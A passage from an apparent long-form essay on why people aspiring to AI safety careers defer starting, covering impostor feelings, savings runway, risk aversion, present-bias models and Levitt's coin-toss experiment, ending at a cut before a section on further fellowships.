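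Experience may keep its value longer than technique. Ord suggested to Wiblin that even an extraordinarily intelligent AI fresh from training would resemble a brilliant graduate applying for a first job, without relationships, knowledge of the organisation or years of watching plans go wrong. He thought acquiring these could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If he's right, a person gains more lasting value from three years inside a regulator or a research group than from three years of courses about them. But the low end of his range is only six months, so this is little reassurance about any particular job.

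He also pointed out a drawback of studying with these systems. A researcher who hands an AI a four-hour task gets the result but misses what they would have learned by doing it. That may work very well for someone in direct work, who wants the result, but a person who is upskilling wants the understanding, and could finish a year of projects with an impressive portfolio and a q not much above 1.

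## Impostor feelings and a standard of readiness that keeps rising

The break-even calculation depends on how good someone would be at the work today, which people with impostor feelings tend to underestimate. Impostor feelings are a persistent belief that one is less able than others think, despite evidence of competence. Suppose someone could already produce one unit of useful work a year, and another year of study would raise that to 1.1. With ten useful years left, this 10% gain falls just short of the 11% needed to break even. But if they believe they would produce only half a unit today, the same year of study seems to more than double their output. So they study, and if the belief doesn't change, they reach the same conclusion next year.

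### How the standard rises

A newcomer may wonder whether she is ready to apply for research jobs. The researchers she knows of are the ones who publish, give talks and appear on podcasts, so she compares herself with them, decides she isn't ready and takes a course. The course improves her skills, but it also introduces her to stronger students and teaches her to read papers that show how much the best researchers know. She then compares herself with these people instead.

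If research ability had a score out of 100, someone preparing to work on AI safety might start at 40 and aim for 60. A year later she is at 50, but the people she admires are at 75, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 25 even though she has improved. Every selective programme has the same effect because it brings strong people together. She could go from eighth out of thirty on an open course to twenty-fifth out of thirty in a fellowship without getting worse at anything. The last person hired for the junior job she wants was probably well below 75.

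People also misjudge how good the others are. One member of the effective altruism community, who had avoided applying for its jobs for many years, had scored 133 or 135 on several IQ tests. Surveys put the average on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI safety community writes, at 140 to 143, so it seemed that this person would almost never be a top candidate. A later analysis put the average at about 128, below the person's own scores. The person had been using IQ to rule out nearly all of these jobs, even though it is a poor guide to who should get a particular job.

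Some people also hold themselves to a standard that the field doesn't meet. One person in alignment often hears newcomers say they have no ideas they believe in, and asks them how many existing research agendas they believe in. They often say fewer than five or ten, out of the work of hundreds of researchers.

Studying relieves the discomfort because it's a sensible response to feeling unready, and a person studying alone doesn't have to show anyone the result. In *The Impostor Phenomenon*, Sakulku and Alexander (2011) describe the cycle psychologists use to explain why people still doubt themselves after they succeed. A task makes them anxious, so they either over-prepare or put it off and then rush. Finishing brings relief and often praise. According to *Connecting the Dots Between Mindset and Impostor Phenomenon*, people who over-prepared believe they succeeded only through exhausting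 effort, while people who rushed credit luck or effort. Neither group credits their own ability, so the next task is just as frightening.

In that cycle the person at least does the task. Someone who responds to doubt by enrolling on another course gets the relief without attempting the job they feel unready for. They have no result to explain away, and they still don't know whether they could do the job. They may also avoid smaller tests, such as asking for help. *High Impostors Are More Hesitant to Ask for Help* (2024) suggests they hesitate because asking might confirm their fear that they don't belong.

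### Staying out, and overworking once in

The accounts from the AI safety and effective altruism communities are testimony, mostly from people who already thought impostor feelings were the problem. One observer of hiring in effective altruism hears about once a week from someone who won't apply for a job because better candidates probably will, or because they would be only slightly better than whoever got it otherwise. The observer suspects that the next-best candidate often doesn't apply for the same reason, and thinks some of the people who say this would get the job. Whether people say it doesn't seem related to their skill. These conversations are with people who were already talking about jobs, so they can't show what share of capable people never apply.

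A commenter in a 2026 discussion wrote that very talented and capable people often refuse to go into AI safety because of impostor syndrome, and called messages about talent a balancing act. Kairos, a field-building organisation, has tried to word its decision emails so that some applicants consider other kinds of work while others don't read too much into a rejection. Kairos can't be certain which group an applicant belongs to, so the same email has to serve both.

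Luisa Rodriguez gives the most detailed account of impostor feelings, which she had from her first year of university. She credited a research internship at the Mayo Clinic to meeting the right person, and a departmental award to professors thinking she was nice. After she published research on nuclear war, the philosopher Will MacAskill asked her to work on a book, which she took as proof that she had fooled him too.

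By her own account, she almost never applied for influential roles she might not get. She turned down a chance to make grants for reducing the risk of nuclear winter because she didn't want anyone, including herself, to find out that she was bad at it. She later described this as choosing certain failure over possible failure. She kept working throughout, but her impostor feelings drove her to work such long hours that she came close to burnout and developed a repetitive strain injury. They also led her to hold back drafts from MacAskill for months.

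Ezra, a composite character described by a psychotherapist whose clients work on AI safety, feels like an impostor both before and after he enters the field. He has a master's degree in public policy, becomes anxious about AI after the release of ChatGPT and starts reading LessWrong. Everyone there seems exceptionally clever, so he hesitates to do anything. He then gets a fellowship at a major AI governance organisation, where many of his colleagues have degrees from places like Harvard and Cambridge, and he stays silent in meetings. When asked to research AI regulation in China, he is afraid to ask his supervisor questions, so he spends many hours looking for answers online and works 80 hours a week. When his supervisor says "Good job", Ezra assumes it is just politeness.

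The psychotherapist advises paying attention to things Ezra controls, for instance by keeping a journal of skills he has improved, such as spotting weak statistics in a paper. That may well make him less anxious, but he couldn't have learned from it, before the fellowship, whether he was ready to apply.

Impostor feelings made both Ezra and Rodriguez work too much as well as hold back, so such feelings don't by themselves predict that someone will defer. Deferral may also cause impostor feelings. One person who had them found that doubts grew in "the gaps" between pieces of feedback, and somebody who studies alone for two years goes a very long time without feedback.

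### What the psychologists have measured

The idea of impostor feelings began with students who had excellent grades and test scores but, Pauline Clance told The Psychologist, kept telling her they were about to fail. One said, "I feel like an impostor here with all these bright people". Clance and a colleague then interviewed dozens of successful women, and *The Imposter Phenomenon in High Achieving Women* (Clance and Imes, 1978) described women with outstanding records who believed they had fooled everyone. Later researchers found the same feelings in men. "Impostor syndrome" is the popular name, but neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists it as a disorder.

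It is unclear how common impostor feelings are, partly because there is no agreed threshold for them. Bravata, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome*, reviewed 62 studies of 14,161 people and found estimates from 9% to 82%. Most of the studies used Clance's questionnaire, in which people rate 20 statements from 1 to 5, giving a total between 20 and 100. Among 654 Korean Catholics, 24% counted as impostors with a cutoff of 62 and 39% with a cutoff of 58. In a survey of 459 Austrian students, 9% had intense impostor feelings, 31% frequent ones and 46% moderate ones, so the prevalence could be reported as 9%, 40% or 86%. The lower figures are more relevant to deferral, since a moderate score may reflect ordinary nerves.

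The same review describes a study in which 137 American college students filled in the questionnaire before a midterm exam and predicted their results. Those with above-median impostor scores expected to do worse and were more anxious, but their grades didn't differ significantly from the others'. Several surveys in the review also found no link between impostor scores and grade point average. *The Impostor Phenomenon and causal attributions of positive feedback on intelligence tests* (Brauer and Proyer, 2022) reports a study in which 76 people took intelligence tests and then received positive feedback. Impostor feelings were unrelated to measured intelligence (correlations no higher than 0.07), but people with stronger impostor feelings were more likely to put their success down to chance (a correlation of 0.40).

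If impostor feelings are unrelated to ability, a person who has them is as likely to be below average as anyone else, so these results don't mean that an anxious newcomer is probably good enough. Neither having impostor feelings nor overcoming them is good evidence of whether someone is ready.

The closest evidence on whether impostor feelings hold careers back comes from *An Inner Barrier to Career Development*, for which Neureiter and Traut-Mattausch (2016) surveyed students, mostly of psychology, and employees of an airport in southern Germany. The table gives the correlations with impostor feelings, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

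| Measure | 212 students | 110 airport employees |
|---|---|---|
| Career planning | −0.23 | −0.76 |
| Job level they would aim for | −0.12 (not significant) | −0.51 |
| Motivation to lead | −0.19 | −0.58 |

Career planning was measured by agreement with statements such as "I have a strategy to achieve my career goals." Lacking such a strategy is fairly close to indefinite deferral, although participants were not asked when they intended to change jobs.

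The correlations among the employees look a little too strong. Their impostor feelings, fear of failure, fear of success, self-esteem and career planning all correlated with one another at about 0.7 to 0.8, as one would expect if some people rate themselves badly on every question. Neureiter and Traut-Mattausch acknowledge this possibility, and also that a survey taken at one moment can't establish what causes what.

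The only measure of behaviour was whether students leaving the laboratory, while the experimenter watched, took a flyer for internships at levels from ordinary staff to management. Students with more impostor feelings tended to take flyers for higher levels, although the correlation was only 0.14. If that result holds up, people who doubt themselves may show more ambition in front of others than they feel in private. An adviser who hears someone talk eagerly about moving into AI safety should probably ask what applications they've sent.

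Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at delay more directly in *When supervisor support is not enough*, asking 962 doctoral students in China whether they wasted time before starting research tasks. A student one standard deviation higher in impostor feelings was about 0.45 standard deviations higher in procrastination, after accounting for neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood) and supervisor support. Support had no significant direct relationship with procrastination and only a small indirect one through impostor feelings. In interviews, some students said clear deadlines and specific recognition helped them, while others delayed whatever their supervisor did. One student, speaking about anxiety and perfectionism, described waiting for "the 'perfect' moment".

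This was again a single survey, and putting off a chapter differs from putting off a career. None of these studies followed people over several years to see whether those with stronger impostor feelings later changed jobs, and none sampled people trying to enter AI safety. Bravata and colleagues, whose search ended in May 2018, found no published study of any treatment, so Rodriguez's progress through therapy is one person's experience.

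### When the doubt is right

Impostor feelings are, by definition, doubts about one's competence that persist despite evidence of it. A newcomer who has never attempted research has no such evidence. She may be right that she isn't ready, but she can't know yet, and calling her doubt impostor syndrome would assume that she is ready. Someone who wants a job training models but can't yet write a working training script needs to learn, and reassurance would do them harm.

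Rodriguez's therapist had her test her doubts through what they called experiments, each of which meant giving up one of her ways of hiding. She took the unnecessary caveats out of her next report, shared an early draft, and asked for explicit criticism. She also told her manager exactly how many hours each task took, so that she could no longer credit praise to secret overtime. Her doubts about her research turned out to be partly right, but she had badly underestimated her usefulness. Her manager gave her substantial negative feedback about her research ability, which was painful, and she concluded that she was a good researcher but not a phenomenal one, and very good at project management and data analysis.

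Other people's judgements contain a lot of error too. In early 2023, a researcher on the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argued that newcomers take negative verdicts far too seriously. They had met a few people who gave up on AI safety after rejections from the training programmes SERI MATS and REMIX, and far too many who were afraid to apply for any technical post after one bad conversation with a top researcher at a conference. Application forms contain little information, and people who do badly in one job may do well in a similar one. One person who replied had been fairly mediocre in three AI safety internships before finding that interpretability suited them.

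Senior researchers disagree about which research is worth doing, and many think some of their colleagues' work is useless. A newcomer who hears a sceptic dismiss a research agenda may take the criticism personally. Reviewers also disagree about finished work. One paper from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, initially received scores of 3, 5 and 9.

The researchers who supplied these stories all eventually succeeded, and people who received ten rejections and deserved them are much less likely to write in. Selectors also sometimes accept people who aren't ready, and the same researcher complained that the community takes praise of people's peers too seriously as well. One acceptance is therefore no more conclusive than one rejection. Poor performance over months in an actual job is better evidence than either, though it too may reflect illness or a bad match.

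### Three sources of outside evidence

The easiest good test of readiness is to have somebody in the field judge a piece of work. The work should resemble the job, such as a replication for a research engineer, a short memo for a policy role, or a budget or event plan for operations. "Would you interview someone who sent you this, and if not, what is missing?" is harder to answer vaguely than "Is this any good?", which invites a polite answer that an anxious person will discount. It also helps to write down beforehand what would count as a yes, because people with impostor feelings are good at finding reasons to dismiss one afterwards. If two readers independently name the same gap, it's probably real, and the person then knows what to study and what would show that they've learned it.

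Applications are another test of readiness, and they can lead to a job. Michael and Akash argue in *Don't think, just apply! (usually)* that people spend as long deciding whether to apply as applying would take, since a first form often needs only 30 to 120 minutes. Applicants can decide later whether they would take the job. Michael and Akash suggest about 20 applications a year for someone looking for work and about 5 for someone who isn't, though they admit that these numbers are "pretty made up". Twenty first forms would take 10 to 40 hours, while Jonny Spicer expected to spend 200 to 500 hours learning machine learning.

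They also answer people who don't apply because they want to spare the employer's time. They guess that organisations would be happy to hear from anyone with at least a 2% chance of being a great fit and a 10% chance of accepting an offer, partly because marking a two-hour work test takes only about ten minutes. The guess looks weaker for posts that attract as many applicants as those Prometheus applied for. At ten minutes each, 700 applications would take nearly three working weeks.

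One rejection from a competitive programme is weak evidence that an applicant isn't ready. Suppose a ready applicant has a 10% chance of an offer from each programme and an unready one has a 2% chance. (These figures are invented, but competitive programmes may not be far off.) Someone who starts out 50% confident that they are ready should lower that to 48% after one rejection, 30% after ten and 15% after twenty. A single offer would raise it from 50% to 83%. A rejection at the first stage is stronger evidence. If ready applicants pass that stage half the time and unready ones 15% of the time, five first-stage rejections would lower the applicant's confidence from 50% to about 7%.

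The sum assumes the decisions are independent, but they often aren't. Five similar fellowships that read the same CV will make the same mistakes, so it's better to apply to different kinds of organisation and to prefer those that set a work test. One applicant with mild impostor feelings writes down a forecast before each round, such as a 10% chance of getting through. A rejection then hurts less, and after a dozen forecasts the applicant can see whether the forecasts were too pessimistic.

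Michael and Akash think that 50 applications is probably too many, and that people should think hard about work tests that take many hours. A reader who agreed with them still found some initial application forms daunting because they include very broad questions, such as how best to spend $10 million on improving the long-term future. The more someone has thought about such a question, the harder it is to answer in 45 minutes, so these forms may put off the careful people an organisation wants. Michael and Akash also rank applications above independent projects, which seems wrong for someone with no work to show. Applicants usually get a yes or no without reasons, while someone who reads a work sample can tell them what to fix. Repeated rounds of applications can also become a substitute for work.

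The right people for a newcomer to compare herself with are those at the same stage. She can look up three people who got the job she wants within the past year and find out what they had done by the day they applied. This corrects the habit of measuring oneself against famous researchers, but it misses rejected applicants with identical records, because they don't appear on staff pages. Asking a hiring manager what the unsuccessful finalists had done would help with that. Classmates from an introductory course are also useful comparisons, especially those who have already applied somewhere.

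These tests may show that someone is ready without making them feel ready. Among the Chinese doctoral students, all of whom had won a place, 43% had frequent or intense impostor feelings. Ezra felt worse after his fellowship accepted him. Neither studying nor success reliably makes people feel ready, so someone waiting for that feeling would do better to decide when to start based on a reader's answer or an employer's offer.

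## Salary, risk and comfort as reasons to stay one more year

Someone can be ready to work on AI safety, with a job offer, and still delay because giving up a salary is hard. For example, three software engineers might each plan to stay one more year for different reasons. The first supports her parents and would miss the rent after three months without pay. The second could afford a year without a salary, but he has thought about it and doesn't want to be looking for work at 45. The third has savings and an offer, but she is comfortable where she is. She likes her team, and resigning would mean an awkward conversation and several tiring months. Pressure to leave might do the comfortable engineer some good, but it could seriously harm the one supporting her parents.

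### People who can't afford to leave

*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a forum post, urges people to offer existing projects free help instead of collecting rejections, but only if they have "a sufficient financial safety net". Many of the comments discuss who has one. Because the commenters chose to take part, their accounts show what kinds of constraint people face but not how common those constraints are.

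One commenter who supported the post said that people with children, other dependants or large student loans often can't give up paid work. They had seen others press people to leave jobs or degrees, and make them feel uncommitted if they refused, when leaving would have put a whole family in financial trouble. Another commenter advised anyone with dependants, or without a safety net from family or country, to concentrate on earning money. Students may have a similar problem, since those who drop out can still owe thousands. A third commenter, apparently speaking from experience, extended the concern to people who hope to have a family later, because living on savings limits who will want a relationship with them.

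People who can't leave a job can sometimes still start direct work. One commenter without financial security had organised mentoring programmes and led a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, while applying for suitable jobs. Another commenter thought most people could find four to eight hours a week alongside a job. That seems optimistic for the parent of a small child, and Jonny Spicer doubted he could find five hours.

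### How much runway is enough

A person with a financial constraint needs to know how much to save. One commenter under *Stop Applying And Get To Work* thought that being financially stable meant having enough money never to feel short of it, rather than just enough to survive. The commenter advised almost everyone to have at least six months more runway than they plan to use, and preferably closer to a year. A follow-up comment suggested having three or more years of runway before quitting, with two for the work and one for finding out how to earn money again. Until then, people could work on AI safety in the evenings and at weekends.

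The choice between these standards can change the wait by years. Suppose someone spends $3,000 a month and plans to work unpaid for a year. They need $54,000 with a six-month cushion, $72,000 with a one-year cushion, and $108,000 for three years of runway. If they start with nothing and save $1,500 a month, reaching these targets takes three, four and six years. Six years is as long as the PhD in Alex Lawsen's calculation, and the saver may learn less than a PhD student would. A well-paid engineer who can save $6,000 a month would reach the same targets in nine months, a year and a year and a half.

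For a well-paid person without dependants, a financial constraint should usually end within a couple of years. If it doesn't, their spending may have risen with their salary. Savings of $54,000 last 18 months at $3,000 a month, but only 13 and a half at $4,000, and the target with a six-month cushion rises to $72,000. The person is then further from the target without having decided to raise it. It helps to write down both the monthly budget and the savings target.

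Living more cheaply makes it easier to leave. Halving monthly spending doubles how long savings last, and it leaves more of each month's salary to put towards the savings target. The post's author had support from the EA Hotel, which provides free or low-cost food and accommodation to people working to improve the world.

The commenters disagreed about whether saving to fund oneself is a good use of money. One said it is usually the most cost-effective donation, because money given away loses some of its effect at each step between donor and work. A sceptic preferred to fund somebody else now, arguing that work done now is worth much more than work done several years later, and that a grant-maker has already judged the other person worth funding. The reply was that the choice depends on how much someone believes in themselves compared with particular other people. The sceptic seems right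 about anyone whose departure is years away and uncertain. Someone who decides to stay and donate part of their salary can start this month.

### When the risk really is too high

Risk aversion means preferring a safer option to a gamble with the same or a somewhat better average result. Suppose an engineer can keep a $100,000 salary or leave for a project that is equally likely to lead to a job paying $160,000 or one paying $50,000. The gamble pays $105,000 on average, but if each doubling of income matters equally to the engineer, it is worth only as much as a guaranteed income of about $89,000. Turning it down therefore makes financial sense. This calculation leaves out the value of the work itself, and the engineer should ask how much income they would give up to do it.

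The risk depends on how easily the person could go back. One commenter counted being able to reliably get a job as a safety net, so an engineer whose old team would rehire her needs less savings. Another warned that AI might have disrupted the job market by the time someone's money runs out. This is a reason to save more before leaving, though people who stay may also lose their jobs to automation.

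Timelines also affect how much financial risk is reasonable. One commenter had worked full-time for five years on reducing the risk of catastrophe, without a salary, and had used up most of their savings. They found this acceptable because they didn't expect to need the money after the singularity, the point at which AI changes everything. That makes sense on very short timelines, but if transformative AI arrives in 2045, they may have to live for two decades without those savings. Someone who thinks 2045 is plausible has good reason to be more careful, even if they care just as much about AI safety.

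### How present bias turns one month into a year

The comfortable engineer has neither excuse, and she may sincerely intend to leave. Present bias, the tendency to give immediate burdens and benefits extra weight over all later ones, can explain why she doesn't. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate it with a choice made in February between seven hours of an unpleasant task on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. You would almost certainly choose the seven hours, but when 1 April comes, you'll probably be tempted to put the task off. The example appeals to common experience, and the rest of the paper is mathematics, with no measurements of how people behave.

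In their model, a person choosing today values a plan at

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is how good or bad today will be and u₁, u₂ and so on are the same for later periods. The factor δ is ordinary impatience, which makes each period count a little less than the one before. Present bias is β. If β is 1, people stick to their plans unless something changes. If it is below 1, everything after today loses value by the same extra proportion, so a task that seemed worth doing next month looks worse when next month arrives.

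O'Donoghue and Rabin separate naive people, who don't foresee that they will feel this way again, from sophisticated people, who do. In one example, a person must spend one of the next four Saturdays writing a report, and will miss the film showing that day. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and β is one half, so a future loss counts half as much as one now. A person without present bias writes the report in the first week and misses the worst film. The naive person compares losing 3 now with half of 5 next week, and goes to the cinema. They do the same in the next two weeks, comparing 5 with half of 8 and then 8 with half of 13, so they write the report in the last week and miss the best film. The sophisticated person waits only one week. In the second week they realise that they would put the report off again in the third, so they compare losing 5 now with half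 of 13 in the fourth week, and write it now.

The comfortable engineer's choice has the same structure. Suppose that switching takes 10 units of effort, and that each month of delay loses her 2 units later. She weights all future amounts at 0.7, however far off they are. Switching today feels like 10 units and switching next month feels like 0.7 × 12, or 8.4, so she waits. She faces the same choice each month and waits again. After a year she has lost 24 units, though she never decided to stay that long.

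If she foresaw this, she would wait two months at most. A two-month delay feels like 0.7 × 14, or 9.8, which is slightly better than 10. A three-month delay feels like 11.2, which is worse. So once she realises that waiting now would mean waiting three months, she switches.

The engineer could also wait forever if she knew she had a present bias but underestimated it, a case O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) added to the model in *Choice and Procrastination*. Suppose her real weight is 0.7 and she believes that from next month it will be 0.72. She then expects her future self to find a two-month delay slightly too long (0.72 × 14 is 10.08) and therefore to switch within two months. She can tolerate a two-month delay today, so she waits. Because she reasons this way every month, an error of 0.02 is enough to keep her in the job indefinitely.

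The harm comes from repetition. With a weight of 0.7, she could lose at most about 4.3 units by giving in to the bias once, but she loses 24 in a year, more than five times as much. Real people have deadlines, and may eventually notice that they have said the same thing eleven times. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept this, but suspect that people learn slowly and don't apply the lesson elsewhere.

In this model, the engineer delays because of what she would feel immediately, such as the discomfort of telling her manager or the loss of a pleasant month. Most of the lost salary comes later, so β reduces its weight along with that of the good the new work would do. A pay cut can make the move a bad choice, but dread of a bad month can stop her even when the move is well worth making. She would switch at once if the immediate effort fell below about 4.7 units, or if the monthly loss rose above about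 4.3. The effort is probably easier to change, so a former colleague who helps with the application may do more for her than another argument about the risks from AI.

Foreseeing one's own weakness can be a disadvantage. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, someone who knows they would put off a paper from Saturday to Sunday writes it on Friday night, although Saturday would be better. Similarly, an engineer who distrusts herself might resign before she has saved enough to live on. Saving is harder still, because spending brings an immediate reward. Someone who expects to spend the money next month anyway may decide to spend it now. *Getting rational now or later* therefore recommends being realistic about future self-control when the costs are immediate and idealistic when the rewards are. For saving, an automatic transfer on payday would probably work better.

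### Why a more important goal can take longer to start

O'Donoghue and Rabin show why people who think AI could cause a catastrophe may still procrastinate about it. People choose which task to do by its total long-run value, but whether they do it today depends mostly on what they would have to give up now compared with what they would lose by a short delay. Higher stakes can lead them to choose a more ambitious task, and ambitious tasks are easier to put off.

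Their numerical example has two tasks, and a person can do only one. Suppose the small task is editing a research group's newsletter, which takes no effort to start, and the large one is leaving a job to join the group, which takes 40 units of effort now. Each brings a benefit in every later period. The person is completely naive, with a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.8. The table shows how good each choice looks today as the benefits double and double again.

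| Benefit per period, small and large task | Small task now | Large task now | Large task next period | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 20 | 26.4 | 8.0 | 19.2 | Small task at once |
| 22 and 40 | 52.8 | 56.0 | 57.6 | Nothing, in every period |
| 44 and 80 | 105.6 | 152.0 | 134.4 | Large task at once |

When the benefits first double, the person stops editing the newsletter and always intends to join the group next period. They end up with nothing, although the newsletter alone was worth 52.8 to them. If they couldn't have joined the group, they would have started editing the newsletter immediately. So adding a better option can also cause procrastination. The same thing happens if the benefits stay at their original level but the person becomes more patient, with δ rising from 0.8 to 0.9.

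In O'Donoghue and Rabin's more familiar example, a person has $10,000 to invest for retirement in 30 years. The money earns 1% in a current account, and they know of an account paying 6%. Because the decision is important, they plan to search for one paying 6.2%, and may put off the search for years. After 30 years, the money would grow to about $57,400 at 6% or $60,800 at 6.2%, but only $13,500 at 1%. If they had only $1,000 to invest, they might have settled for the 6% account.

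This effect occurs only when people have present bias, are at least somewhat naive about it, and have more than one option. With a single option, greater importance generally makes people act sooner. Even with several, very high stakes can end the delay, as the last row of the table shows. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that the effect is possible, but not that it is common. It may help explain why Spicer gave low priority to a risk he took seriously, but his doubts about whether the work suited him may also help explain this.

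Two comments under *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describe something closer to indefinite deferral. The post tells readers to identify the scenario they most want to prevent and the one to three best ways to prevent it. One reader found this too overwhelming to have a preference. Another had spent a long time calculating the answer before noticing that not specialising was "slowly killing" them, and guessed that at least some people should list their top five and throw dice.

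### What happened when people tossed a coin

In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Levitt (2020) ran a randomised experiment on people who couldn't make up their minds. For about a year from January 2013, visitors to his website chose a dilemma, said how likely they were to make the change, and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually told them to make the change within two months, and tails to leave things as they were for at least two months. He surveyed them two and six months later, and also surveyed friends whom some of them had named. He collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 on whether to quit a job.

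Many people followed the coin toss. After two months, getting heads had raised the share who reported making a change by 25 percentage points across all questions and by 11 points for important ones. For quitting a job, the increase was only 6 points after two months and 7 after six. So the coin probably made no difference for more than nine in ten of those deciding whether to quit.

Status quo bias is a preference for the current state of affairs simply because it is current. The two-month results show some sign of it. Only half of the people who got heads (change) had made the change, while three quarters of those who got tails (stay) had stayed. Among people who had been certain they would make the change, about 80% did after heads and fewer than half after tails. By six months, participants overall had made slightly more changes than they had predicted they would make in two, which looks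 more like delay than permanent inertia. These figures cover every kind of decision, including diets, so they are only indirect evidence about jobs. On the important questions, participants were roughly 6 percentage points less likely to have changed by six months for each extra decade of age, which may reflect mortgages and children as much as bias.

Standard economic theory predicts that people torn between two options should be about equally happy whichever they take. Six months later, those who had quit their jobs were 1.9 points happier than those who had stayed, on what must have been a ten-point scale. (Levitt calls it a seven-point scale in places, but the average answer was above 7, and Levitt (2016), the working-paper version of *Heads or Tails*, gives it as 1 to 10.) That comparison proves little, because people with better prospects may be more likely to quit.

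Levitt therefore used the coin toss, whose result couldn't depend on anyone's prospects. By this method, quitting raised happiness after six months by 5.2 points, with a standard error of 2.3, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 9.7. A typical effect of 5.2 is hard to believe, since it would take someone from 4 to above 9. The method divides the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share who quit. The coin changed that share by only 7 percentage points, so a happiness gap of about 0.36 points becomes 5.2. Any other effect of the coin on reported happiness is multiplied in the same way, so if getting heads made people report being 0.1 points happier for some reason besides quitting, it would add 1.4 points to the estimate.

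The estimate for all the important decisions together is more precise and more believable, a gain of 2.2 points after six months with a standard error of 0.65. After two months the estimated gain was only 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The participants were also unusual. Levitt recruited mostly through media connected with *Freakonomics*, the popular brand he helped create, so they tended to be young, male, highly educated and well disposed towards him. All were struggling with a decision and willing to flip a coin to help make it. He received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six, partly because the experiment ended before some people were due for the second survey. Participants knew he wanted them to follow the coin, and some may have falsely reported doing so. He concluded that his estimates of the coin's influence on behaviour were probably upper limits,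 but saw less reason to expect a strong bias in the happiness results.

In the press release *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt offered a rule of thumb for anyone who can't decide: "choose the action that represents a change". This goes further than his evidence. A father might hesitate to quit because he would be happier but have less money for his children. If he quits and is happier, that doesn't show his caution was a mistake. Happiness is also a poor measure of whether someone does useful work on AI safety.

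The rule can even encourage deferral, because for an engineer choosing between her present job and a master's degree, the degree is the change. Levitt's experiment included 1,203 coin tosses on going back to school, and the estimated effect on happiness after six months was almost exactly zero, with a standard error of 1.3. At most, the experiment should make people a little more willing to leave if they are financially secure and evenly torn, unlike the engineer who supports her parents.

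### Telling procrastination from a decision to stay

Staying in a job looks the same from outside whatever the reason. Some people have changed their minds about the work but keep saying "next year" because it's easier than telling friends in the movement that they aren't coming. How people act when their circumstances change is better evidence of their reasons. The signs in this table follow from the definitions and models above, not from a study of people entering AI safety.

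| Reason for staying | What the person does | What they do when money is no longer a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Financial constraint | Names an amount, saves towards it and applies for paid safety jobs | Leaves, or starts the agreed next step |
| Risk aversion | Tries to reduce the risk, for example by asking for unpaid leave or applying before resigning | Accepts a secure job, but may still refuse a short grant |
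| Change of mind | Stops preparing and can say what changed | Stays, without setting another date |
| Present bias | Keeps the plan but delays the unpleasant first step | Finds a reason to wait a little longer |

The savings target is the easiest thing to check. Someone who said in January that $54,000 would be enough, and has it by December, should now be resigning or applying. A new baby, a rent increase or redundancies among their friends would justify raising the target to $72,000. Wanting a bit more would not, because that was just as true in January and they should have included it then. One unjustified increase may be a planning mistake, but after two or three, it's reasonable to doubt that money is the reason they're staying. Prometheus never named an amount, so this check was impossible.

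A secure offer tests risk aversion in a similar way. An engineer who says she can't face insecurity should be interested in a permanent safety job at close to her current pay. If she never opens the application form for one, something other than insecurity is stopping her, possibly impostor feelings. Asking whether she would accept such a job is less useful, since a naive procrastinator will sincerely say yes. Her excuses can also change over time, from the bonus to a project she should finish to the state of the job market. Each may be true, but a person with one real constraint usually gives the same reason until that constraint is gone.

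None of these signs can separate present bias from status quo bias, because both predict that people will stay when they have said they would leave. Reducing the effort of moving might help tell them apart. If the engineer hesitates mainly because of that effort, which suggests present bias, she will probably move once somebody else drafts the application and arranges the interview. If she simply prefers what she already has, which suggests status quo bias, this help will make much less difference.

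People who have decided against AI safety work should be able to say so. One of the strongest supporters of unpaid work in the comments on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* had gone five years without a salary, and still wrote that it isn't a requirement for being a moral person. Someone who says "I've thought about it and I'm staying" can stop studying machine learning at weekends and stop feeling guilty, which they probably won't do if they say "next year" for the fifth time.

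## How courses, degrees and application rounds lead to more of the same

People can also spend years preparing without meaning to put anything off. Suppose someone decides to do something about AI safety. She can find a course in ten minutes, with a set application deadline, end date and certificate. There may be nothing to sign up for if she wants to start direct work, so she has to pick a problem, find out who is already working on it, guess what would help them and decide for herself when she has finished. So she takes the course, and when it ends she faces the same choice again.

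### Why the next course is the easy choice

Course providers offer a next step to everyone who finishes. Each BlueDot Impact course takes 25 to 40 hours, but someone who takes three 40-hour courses at five hours a week will spend nearly six months on them, and by then there will probably be new courses.

A forum post from 2026, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, arranges dozens of programmes in a grid, by subject and by how ready people should be before they apply. The upper rows hold introductory courses, mentored projects and competitive fellowships. The bottom row lists activities that need no application, such as hackathons, writing in public and responding to a policy consultation. The grid is useful, but it puts responding to a consultation below the introductory courses, even though a good response is direct work. Someone who has finished one of those courses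 might easily see responding to a consultation as a step backwards.

Universities make further study an even easier choice, because they have an admissions calendar and nobody asks a student why she hasn't started work yet. Credentials are also useful. MATS (2026) reports on a voluntary 2025 survey answered by 123 former fellows of MATS, a ten-week research fellowship. When they explained how the fellowship had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, but they had little reason to exaggerate the benefit to their CVs in particular.

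Employers seem to want fewer of these credentials than newcomers collect. For 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people who run organisations in the field described who they hope to hire. Several said that one BlueDot course or fellowship can give a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background in AI for any role except technical research. For policy roles, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many people it approached, so the 38 may not be typical. When respondents recommended ways to upskill, they mostly named programmes, starting with BlueDot's courses, then five fellowships. A reader could take that list as a sequence to complete, though nothing in the answers suggests that anyone needs more than one or two.

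### Second and third fellowships

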